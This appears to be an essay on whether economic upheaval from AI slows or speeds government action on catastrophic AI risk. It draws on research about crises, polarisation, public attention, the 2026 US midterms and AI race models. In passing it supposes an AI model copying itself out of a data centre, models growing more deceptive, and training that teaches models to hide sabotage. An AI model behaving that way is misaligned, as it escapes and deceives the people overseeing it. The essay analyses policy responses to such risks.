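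This may not mean that governments were paralysed, because the score rises when a government frees its financial markets and falls when it tightens control. If one government responds to a crash by deregulating and another by regulating, both have acted, but their changes can cancel out in the average. Mian and colleagues also counted large changes in either direction, but the estimates were too noisy to show whether crises made reform more or less common. They call the evidence of gridlock "less clear-cut" than the evidence of polarisation.

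Some governments did act after financial crises. Sweden and Finland reduced creditors' legal rights after their banking crisis in the early 1990s, and Indonesia and Thailand did so after the Asian crisis of 1997–98. This was difficult because it took bargaining power from lenders, who had good reason to resist.

### Imports, robots and the political centre

Job losses are a closer comparison with AI than bank failures are. Between 2000 and 2010, China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% to 15.1%, and many American factories closed. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compares places whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition with places that faced less. To exclude the effects of changes in American demand, it uses only the part of import growth that came from China's growing ability to export.

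Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress rose by 13.2 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. Most of that gain came at the expense of moderate Democrats. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, moderate Democrats lost to liberal ones instead. Between 2002 and 2010, donations also rose faster in the more exposed district, by about 35% from donors on the left and 23% from donors on the right, with no clear change among moderate donors.

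Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". If they are right, the shock removed some of the legislators most likely to support a bill that needs votes from both parties. But they compared places with each other, so their results cannot show how polarised Congress as a whole would have been without the imports, and the parties had been moving apart since the late 1970s.

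Their article also cites a 2015 study by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall of how members of Congress voted. Representatives from hard-hit districts became more likely to support protectionist trade bills, the policy people connected with their lost jobs, but did not otherwise change their voting systematically. If layoffs caused by AI had the same effect, they would win votes for protecting jobs but few for controlling dangerous models.

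Robots have had political effects too. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that people with similar education and backgrounds held in the same region before robots arrived, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. According to Bocconi University, where the three work, voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than voters at the 25th, when average support was only about 5%.

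*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), a working paper on the same subject, found that people exposed to automation were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Exposure is a prediction in both papers, so neither shows that these people lost their jobs to robots. A vote for the radical right also doesn't show that a government did less.

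IFOW's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, a summary of a review by the political scientists Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer, reports that people who lose their jobs to technology may blame something else and then support policies that do not fit the problem. For example, a bookkeeper who was replaced by software but blames immigration might vote for border controls, which would not address job losses caused by software.

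### Waiting for the other side to pay

After the First World War, politicians in France, Germany and Italy broadly agreed that they had to close large budget deficits, but disagreed about which taxes to use. The right wanted indirect taxes and a flat-rate income tax, and the left wanted levies on capital and higher rates for the rich. In 1926 the French prime minister Raymond Poincaré finally stabilised the currency with a programme much like one he had proposed in 1924.

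In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) tried to explain why countries endure years of damage before adopting a policy that was available all along. They borrowed a model from biology called the war of attrition, in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. Each knows how much the fight is harming it, but not how much it is harming the other.

In the political version, two groups can each block a reform that would benefit both, and whichever gives way first pays the larger share. Suppose the reform costs 100 in new taxes, of which the loser pays 70 and the winner 30. Winning is then worth 40. Inflation costs each group 4 for every month without reform, and each thinks there is a 15% chance that the other will give way within the month. Waiting a month brings an expected gain of 0.15 × 40 = 6 and costs 4, so both groups wait. In this simplified version,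 a group gives way when

c > p × (2α − 1) × C,

where c is its monthly cost of waiting, p is the chance that the other group gives way that month, C is the cost of the reform, and α is the loser's share.

Both groups are behaving sensibly, yet together they lose 8 a month and will still have to pay the 100. They delay because neither knows the other's costs. If each knew, the weaker group would see that it was going to lose and give way at once.

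Now suppose a currency crash raises one group's monthly cost from 4 to 9. That is more than the expected gain of 6, so the group gives way. The economists Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli argued in 1993 that a crisis can leave a country better off for this reason. Without the crash, a 20-month stalemate would cost the two groups 160. With the crash they lose 13 a month, or 78 if the reform takes 6 months to pass. They lose less with the crash than without it as long as the reform passes within twelve months.

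The formula also shows how a shock can fail to end a stalemate. If the loser has to pay 90, winning is worth 80 and waiting a month has an expected gain of 12, so even the group losing 9 a month holds out. Alesina and Drazen treat a high loser's share (α) as a sign of a polarised society. A shock that makes waiting more painful but also polarises politics, as banking crises seem to, may therefore give groups reasons both to concede and to hold out.

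### Does crisis bring reform?

The idea that crises make governments more willing to reform is hard to test fairly, because only countries that have high inflation can carry out reforms to stop it. Reforms would therefore follow crises in the data even if crises did not make governments more willing to act. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) reviews several attempts to get around this problem.

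Drazen and William Easterly checked whether countries that ranked worst on some measure later overtook countries that had been doing better. Those with the worst inflation did, but those with the worst budget deficits or growth did not. The inflation result is hard to explain if crises only create something to fix. Javier Hamann and Alessandro Prati studied inflation above 40% a year and found that attempts to stop it succeeded more often when it had been higher. The war of attrition model predicts that reform becomes more likely as time passes, but they did not find this, perhaps because people had adapted by linking wages and prices to inflation.

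Alesina and colleagues studied a large sample of rich and developing countries and found that governments were more likely to stabilise deficits and inflation during a crisis. They were also more likely to do so just after an election, under a president, with a large majority, or when other institutions could do little to block the executive. IMF programmes had at best a weak effect. The researchers warn that cause and effect are difficult to separate in all of these results.

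Strong governments can impose the costs of stabilisation on people too weak to object. In France and Italy in the 1920s, the working class bore a disproportionate share. The Italian stabilisation of 1922–24 also coincided with Mussolini's rise to power, so prompt reform is not always a sign of a healthy political system.

This research is the best evidence that upheaval can push m below 1, but it may not apply to AI, because it depends on the problem hurting the people who could block a solution. Hyperinflation hurts nearly all of them. The risk of losing control of an AI system does not hurt its developer this month, and continuing development may be very profitable. The developer's c is then zero or negative, and layoffs elsewhere in the economy do not raise it.

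The French parties also had time to spend two years finding out which of them was weaker. If a warning leaves 14 months to act, a two-year stalemate would use up all of that time, even if both sides would eventually have agreed.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Officials have to notice a warning before anyone can bargain over the response. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of how they fail to notice.

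In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. That September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. This looked like an obvious clue only after the attack on 7 December. At the time, Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and other evidence pointed to an attack on the Philippines, South-East Asia or the Soviet Union.

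Wohlstetter called the true clues "signals" and the misleading or irrelevant ones "noise". In her account, Washington had plenty of signals before Pearl Harbor, but nobody could pick them out until the attack showed which clues had mattered. Earlier alerts had also come to nothing. When Washington warned in late November that war might be close, the army's commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

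Upheaval would add false alarms, making real warnings harder to pick out. Suppose an AI safety office receives 20 alarming reports a year, 2 of them signs of real danger, and has enough staff to investigate 50, so it investigates all 20. If fraud, hacking and rumour raise the total to 100 and the office cannot tell which reports are serious, it can investigate only half and will miss both real ones about a quarter of the time. More staff would solve this particular problem if the office could find people with the right skills.

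Later historians have questioned how many signals there were. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in 1991 that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, so the problem was too little intelligence rather than too much noise. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared failures with successes and concluded that officials rarely act on broad warnings, however many there are, but do act when a warning is precise and they are willing to listen. Six months after Pearl Harbor, codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz roughly when and where the Japanese fleet would attack Midway, and he trusted them enough to have his carriers waiting.

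If Dahl is right, upheaval should do less harm to precise warnings than to vague ones. A log showing that a named model copied itself out of a particular data centre on Tuesday can stand out even in a bad year, while a general finding that models are becoming more deceptive probably can't.

### Ignoring a problem, then overreacting

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied how governments divide their attention. Committees and agencies can work on hundreds of subjects at once, but a large policy change usually needs the attention of presidents, ministers or party leaders, who can deal with only a few. Most subjects therefore stay with specialists, who make small adjustments.

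Jones and Baumgartner tested whether the US government responds to news in proportion by measuring the yearly change in each category of federal spending since the Second World War. If a government responded in proportion to a steady flow of many kinds of news, the changes would roughly form a bell curve. They found far more tiny changes than a bell curve would predict, fewer moderate ones, and more enormous ones. They concluded that officials neglect a problem until the pressure becomes too great and then make up for it all at once. The pattern was more extreme for budgets and laws, which have to pass through many stages of approval, than for hearings or news coverage. In 2009 they and a larger group of researchers found the same pattern in the budgets of several other democracies.

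A response like this has no fixed m, because ten moderate warnings might lead to almost no action and an eleventh might lead to sweeping legislation within weeks. Upheaval could push a government over the threshold sooner, or push it over on some other subject. A sudden correction also tends to overshoot, which is a problem if officials have to write careful technical rules.

Budgets are an imperfect test of how governments handle emergencies, because a ministry can respond to a warning without spending much. The shape of the curve also shows that change is uneven, but not why.

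### Leaders under stress

Upheaval also affects leaders. In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed documents that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War. As the crisis deepened, they wrote more about the shortage of time. They increasingly believed that their own side had no choice, while their enemies could still back down. Holsti linked this to laboratory research in which moderate stress often improved performance, but severe stress narrowed attention and made people cling to familiar ideas.

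Governments can still make good decisions in a crisis. In 1987, Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth rated how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises after the Second World War. Some groups considered the alternatives carefully, and they tended to get better results than those that did not. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined many laboratory experiments in 2016 and found that stress made decisions slightly riskier and worse on average. Those experiments mostly involved brief stress in people with no advisers, conditions very different from running a government through a bad year.

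Stress probably affects what leaders decide more than how fast they decide it. The leaders of 1914 decided quickly but badly. A similar mistake in response to a warning about AI might be to conclude within days that the only choice was to build a stronger system before a rival did.

### When governments act quickly

The research is more consistent if m depends on who gets the blame. When people see a disaster as coming from outside, support for the government rises for a few years, and the government can use it to pass difficult measures. When they think the authorities let it happen, the government loses votes just as it needs them. An AI-assisted attack by a hostile state would probably have the first effect. A disaster caused by a model that the government had approved, or was using itself, would look more like a banking crash.

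Strong executives reach agreement faster, but they may notice problems later. In 2017 Baumgartner and colleagues compared the budgets of Brazil, Turkey, Malta and Russia in more and less democratic periods. They found that authoritarian governments swung even more between neglect and drastic change, although fewer people could block them. A likely reason is that such governments hear less from journalists, opposition parties and independent groups. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an 18-month response, concentrated power cuts the time to reach agreement from 10 months to 5 but lengthens the time to recognize the problem from 4 months to 8. The response would still take 17 months.

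How the burden is divided also matters. A pause imposed on one AI company gives it a strong reason to fight, because its competitors gain whatever it loses. If the pause binds all the leading companies equally, α is close to one half among them, and each has less to gain by holding out. They might still resist together, but the war-of-attrition model suggests that a rule covering all of them could pass sooner than a milder rule aimed at the company that caused the last accident.

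Quick action is also more likely when one body can act alone. Banking crises weaken parliamentary majorities, which makes a new law harder to pass but matters much less for a regulator that already has the power to halt a training run. Giving an agency that power in calm times would be one way to keep m close to 1 later.

### How a labour shock from AI would compare

Job losses from AI would share features with each of the shocks that researchers have measured.

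| | Banking crisis | Import competition | AI replacing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months | About a decade | Gradual so far, but could accelerate |
| Who suffers first | Borrowers, savers and workers nationwide | Factory towns | Young people in exposed jobs |
| Whom people are likely to blame | Banks and the government | China and supporters of free trade | AI companies and employers, or someone unconnected |
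| Who gains | Very few people | Consumers and importers | AI companies, their customers and many workers |
| Effect on politics | Governing parties lose 4 to 6 points | Moderates lose seats | Not yet clear |

Disruption from a slow AI takeoff resembles import competition in being uneven and fairly slow. But when a factory closes, its town loses customers and tax revenue, house values fall, and the town has its own representative in Congress. The young workers whose employment has fallen in American payroll data are scattered across many cities. They would probably have less influence on elections than the same number of people in a few districts, at least while older workers keep their jobs.

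Automation also creates more winners than import competition does. In Bocconi University's account, Colantone points out that firms adopting robots tend to be growing, so a government can in principle tax them to compensate the losers. Import competition destroyed the local firms that might have paid. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, describe a large group of skilled workers whose lives have slowly improved as workplaces became more digital. If AI benefits most office workers in the same way, the political effect could be small. If it becomes able to do their whole jobs, far fewer workers will benefit this way, and studies of industrial robots will be a poor guide.

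A fast labour shock could turn into something closer to a banking crisis. Laid-off professionals with large mortgages might default in numbers that threatened banks. A collapse in the value of AI companies could also threaten banks that had lent heavily to build data centres. Funke and colleagues included only crises in the banking system, so a fall in share prices alone would not count. If the state rescued AI companies or their lenders, voters would have much the same grievance as they did after 2008.

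Past shocks suggest that the effect would be moderate while the losses remain gradual. Legislatures would become somewhat more divided, and laws that need votes from several parties would take longer, so m would be somewhat above 1 for those laws. m might hardly change for an order that an existing regulator can give by itself. None of the studies measured a shock as large as the replacement of most office work within a few years, and a government facing that could behave quite differently.

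## Whether anger over jobs helps or hinders action on catastrophic risk

A labour shock would change what voters worry about as well as whom they elect. A truck driver who expects to lose work to AI has a reason to want it regulated, whatever they think about superintelligence. Upheaval would make warnings about catastrophe harder to act on if fear for jobs displaced fear of catastrophe, but if people can hold both fears, the driver and a safety researcher might support the same law.

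### Worry and attention

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they become more worried about one threat they worry less about others. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, which Weber co-wrote, compares this with a similar hypothesis about attention, in which people who focus more on one threat focus less on others. The two hypotheses are distinct because someone can stop reading about climate change without becoming less afraid of it.

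Researchers could test both ideas during Covid, because a frightening new threat arrived within weeks while climate change stayed as dangerous as before. Oleg Smirnov and colleagues at Stony Brook University analysed tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes their finding that as Covid cases and deaths rose, these tweets became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. The researchers took this as support for Weber's hypothesis.

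But tweets are a poor measure of worry. The people who kept tweeting about the climate during the pandemic may have differed from those who tweeted about it before, and a frightened person may simply post about something else. Surveys that follow the same people avoid some of these problems. In Britain, 1,858 people were surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Their concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and they rated it a bigger threat than Covid.

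Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, measured worry and attention separately. As people worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about them. This suggests that attention is more limited than worry.

If AI is similar, mass layoffs would leave people about as afraid of losing control of AI as they were before, but fewer of them would follow the news about that risk. The change wouldn't show up in a poll that asked how worried they were, so a politician who relied on such polls would miss it, at least until a safety bill came up and few constituents called about it.

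The comparison with Covid may be too pessimistic, because the virus had little to do with climate change. The same few companies would be responsible for both the layoffs and a system that escaped control, so a voter following one story will probably hear about the other.

### Talk of extinction and present harms

People arguing about AI have usually made the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested this, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about how much various risks concerned them.

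The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more overall. In the University of Zurich's account of the work, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is some evidence that the two worries can coexist, but it doesn't show whether anger over jobs would displace concern about catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi found that a small increase in the weaker worry, about catastrophe, did not displace the stronger one, about immediate harms. Upheaval would increase the stronger worry, and several years of lost salaries would affect people much more than a few headlines.

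*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the experiments to support a general rule that people should assume claims of distraction are false unless there is evidence for them, though it grants that distraction sometimes happens. The rule seems reasonable for worry, but less so for attention and legislative time.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that focusing on near-term harms is a better way to win public support for governing AI than warning about extinction. They write that extinction campaigns have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between the danger and their own lives. Concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on employment, relationships and mental health.

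They support this with message tests, which measure what people say after reading a message. The tests can't show what a supporter recruited through fear of unemployment would do later. That person might turn up to demand limits on superintelligence, or might stop taking part once the government extends unemployment benefits.

### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026 most Americans were worried about both jobs and human control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC interviewed in September thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About 80% said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers.

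If 80% chose each, at least 60% must have chosen both, since

0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

The true overlap is probably larger. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported each priority, but the parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries.

Other polls had similar results. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

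Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His answers show how one person can worry about both jobs and catastrophic risk. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, said people could relate to it, and added that he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

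This evidence doesn't show how much people would give up for either goal. Respondents could call every priority very important without having to choose among them, as a legislature must when it decides which bills to debate. Labow also reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a politician who acts on these worries may get little credit.

### What candidates talked about

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, which are all near-term harms.

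Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. For 2020 to 2024, it found only two advertisements from Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech. Most of the new advertisements linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but that was a minor theme. The group wants Democrats to campaign this way, so its view that the message wins elections deserves some caution.

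Pollsters disagreed widely about how much AI mattered to voters. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

Both figures could be right. Buchanan's list seems to have made voters choose between AI, inflation and other issues, while NBC let them call several things major factors. NBC's question also included data centres. Many voters cared about AI, but it was the top concern of very few, which fits the finding that many people worry about AI but few give it much attention. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) similarly concludes that AI did not decide most votes outside some local contests.

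Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres and related development. Voters in places that passed restrictions did not divide much by party, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes.

Members of Congress did divide by party over data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated lawmakers from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Campaigners who tie a rule about catastrophic risk to a fight over data centres may therefore win over voters but lose Republican legislators' support. Gain-of-function research similarly became harder to restrict once people associated the issue with one side of the dispute over Covid.

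### Who won with AI money

Gage counted about $72 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, which are campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Groups that opposed strict regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favoured it spent $44.4 million.

The main industry network, Leading the Future, got its money largely from the founders of the venture capital firm a16z and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. Its biggest bet, Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), was on the Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

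Gage divides the other side into two factions. The safety faction, which Anthropic funded heavily, thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading developers. The faction Gage calls AI populists thinks the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, and wants to make the industry's money a political liability.

The populists' groups reported that all 11 of their targets lost, but both groups had targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten people lost. Of the safety network's candidates in Gage's guide, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. One would expect these results in a Democratic landslide whatever the groups had spent, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the landslide are hard to separate.

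Politicians may draw the lesson anyway. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money, which would help a safety bill even if the money was never as powerful as they thought. But if they believe that campaigning against data centres and billionaires won the election, they will probably want to do more of it, and they have no similar reason to think that promising to test models won them any seats.

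### Banning chatbots from school

Officials can act quickly on an immediate harm. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

They did so before researchers knew much about the effects. A Stanford review in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. The officials apparently did not need stronger evidence, perhaps because parents could see the harm they feared at home and because a district can lift a ban if it proves mistaken.

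A school district, like the regulators discussed earlier, can also act alone. It does not need the agreement of a rival district or a hostile president, and AI companies lose little when 12-year-olds stop using their products in class. A measure that stopped a company from training its next model would need wider agreement and would hurt the company more.

The bans do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, but they probably didn't divert effort from it either, since school officials in Los Angeles were never going to test frontier models. Near-term harms compete with catastrophic risks for attention mainly where one body has to handle both, and in the United States that body is usually Congress or a state legislature.

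### What the measures would do

Some proposals that come out of anger over near harms would also reduce catastrophic risk, and others would have no effect on it.

| Measure | Near harm it addresses | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Charging data centres more for electricity | Household bills | Very small |
| Reporting layoffs caused by AI | Job losses | Small, though it would help governments track upheaval |
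| Keeping companion chatbots from children | Self-harm and dependence | Very small |
| Local bans on data centres | Bills, water and noise | Possibly large, if they slow the growth of computing power |
| Making developers liable for damage | Fraud, accidents and faulty products | Moderate, since it rewards caution |
| Reporting safety incidents | Hacking and outages | Moderate, since governments would recognise warnings sooner |
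| Testing and approval before release | Hacking and other misuse | Potentially large, if tests find the danger and regulators can refuse |

Job losses have produced the fewest useful proposals. At a panel that Mills covered, the moderator asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, admitted that there was not yet a robust set of answers. Ideas included retraining and rules about layoffs, though Mamo thought it would be hard to establish when automation had caused a layoff.

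Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. A company that expects to pay damages for losing a hospital's records has a reason to protect them, but nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed both the claimants and the judges. Persily also favoured pre-release testing and incident reporting.

Legislators have sometimes pursued near and distant dangers together. In the autumn of 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and about two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots. That autumn the Republican US senator Josh Hawley introduced bills, each with a Democratic co-sponsor, on children's use of chatbots, reporting of AI layoffs, and government testing of advanced models for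 dangers including loss of control.

Hawley's interest in children and jobs evidently did not displace his interest in the risk of losing control of AI. But introducing a bill is easy, and most never pass. California's record also suggests that milder safety bills are more likely to become law, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter one in 2024.

### Electricity bills and computing power

The near-term harm behind moratoria on data centres may do the most to slow dangerous AI, even though its connection to that danger is the least obvious. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity.

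Suppose capacity was going to double in a year, from 100 units to 200, but moratoria stop 45% of the new building. Capacity then grows by 55 units a year and takes 100/55 years, or about 22 months, to reach 200, which is a delay of ten months. If the point of no return were delayed by only half as long, five months, the 18-month response in the earlier example would arrive a month early instead of four months late.

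Voters worried about their electricity bills would have gained that time without meaning to. But AI companies could keep training new models by selling less computing power to customers or building in other countries. The moratoria might also end just as the companies finished installing more efficient chips. And the extra time would help only if somebody used it, which homeowners who have blocked a data centre have no particular reason to do.

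### Carrying safety along, or trading it away

The hopeful view is that a broad coalition will get rules on catastrophic risk passed along with other rules on AI. Mamo found that voters were angry at a world that seemed to be "spinning faster" more than at any one thing AI had done. Such general anger could support many different laws. Safety advocates with a testing bill ready could offer it to legislators who want to respond, as the transit advocates Kingdon described did with theirs.

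Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said at the panel Mills covered that he understood the idea of starting with children but thought there was too little time. He wanted comprehensive federal oversight, including an agency that could evaluate systems before release.

A coalition of this kind can break up, though, if its larger groups can get what they want without the others. For example, in a chamber of 100 members where a bill needs 60 votes, 40 members might want rules to protect children and not care about testing, while 20 want testing. If the two groups put both measures in one bill, they have the 60 votes to pass it.

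Now 25 members who are friendly to the industry offer to vote for the children's rules if the bill leaves testing out. The 40 can pass those rules with 65 votes, so they no longer need the 20. An AI company might also prefer this deal, since age checks cost it far less than a regulator that can block a release. The members who wanted testing helped build the pressure but don't get a testing requirement.

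The bargain could also involve the states. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state ones. Congress might pass national protections for children and, in exchange, cancel a state's rules on reporting incidents. That would leave governments with less warning than before.

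The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the 40 do not care. About as many voters want AI kept under human control as want workers protected, so a legislator who drops testing risks some embarrassment. But voters might not notice, because a clause about who approves a frontier model is much easier to remove quietly than a promise to protect children.

### What the new Congress may do

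The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. WilmerHale expects AI to top its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas on how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. These could reveal evidence about dangerous systems, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

The same committees have many other issues to investigate. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) names affordability, federal power and civil liberties, alleged corruption, and national security as the issues that will drive their work, with AI and data centres prominent throughout. In statements collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a swift investigation of the chip company Nvidia and the Commerce Department. He accused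 them of malfeasance and corrupt abuse of power. Staff who spend the spring investigating Nvidia will have less time to review safety tests.

Hashim is more optimistic about legislation. He predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act proposal, one that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks strict liability or moratoriums on data centres may also be possible. If he is right, anger over household bills and jobs will have helped elect the people who passed a law on catastrophic risk, even though few of them campaigned on it.

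Such a bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats won 55 seats there and 256 in the House, so they would need five Republican senators. Trump would also have to sign the bill, and he has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could change Trump's mind. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urges Republicans to write Trump's own AI accord into law, which suggests that some in the party want to compete on safety. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans to override him.

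## Whether rivals act on warnings

Trump opposes a slowdown because, he argues, China would pull ahead, and companies give the same reason about each other. Even if every developer believes a warning, they may all keep going, because each gains if the others pause and loses ground if it pauses alone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view of competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing has the higher payoff whatever the other developer does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and each gets 1.

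The article then argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, because it makes a catastrophe more likely and makes rivals more likely to race too. In the example, a warning might convince both developers that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might not survive. Neither would then want to break a joint pause, which is worth 3. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so the remaining obstacle to a pause would be distrust rather than conflicting interests.

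### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so more safety lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

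A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/2. Gain and cost balance when s = µ/(2e). For n teams, the probability of disaster is

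1 − µ/(e × n),

as long as µ is less than e × n. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, that is 50%. Setting µ to 1 means that the strongest possible team's advantage over the weakest is no bigger than what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

Now suppose the teams learn that their abilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The leader can set its safety no higher than the gap in ability divided by the enmity, which is 0.3/1 = 0.3. If it were any more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to take bigger risks to overtake it. So the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. The average risk over all the gaps that could occur is 67%.

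| What the two teams know (µ = 1) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead. With five teams and an enmity level of 1, the risk is 80% if no team knows any team's ability and 83% if every team knows them all. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it.

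The model leaves out most of what a government would try to do. In it, some team always builds the AI, and no team can wait or obey a regulator. But Armstrong and colleagues suggested that friendlier teams might agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow.

### News about a rival and news about a danger

The information in that model is about how far along the teams are. In real life, it might be a leak that a competitor's newest AI model now does most of the competitor's research. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied how people behave in a race like this. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A game is very different from decision-making at a company, but the result fits the 2013 model.

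Other warnings concern a danger that is as bad for the leader as for everyone else, such as a finding that the usual training method teaches models to hide sabotage. Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider such warnings, but their formula can be adapted to them. Whether rivals act then depends on what the warning reveals.

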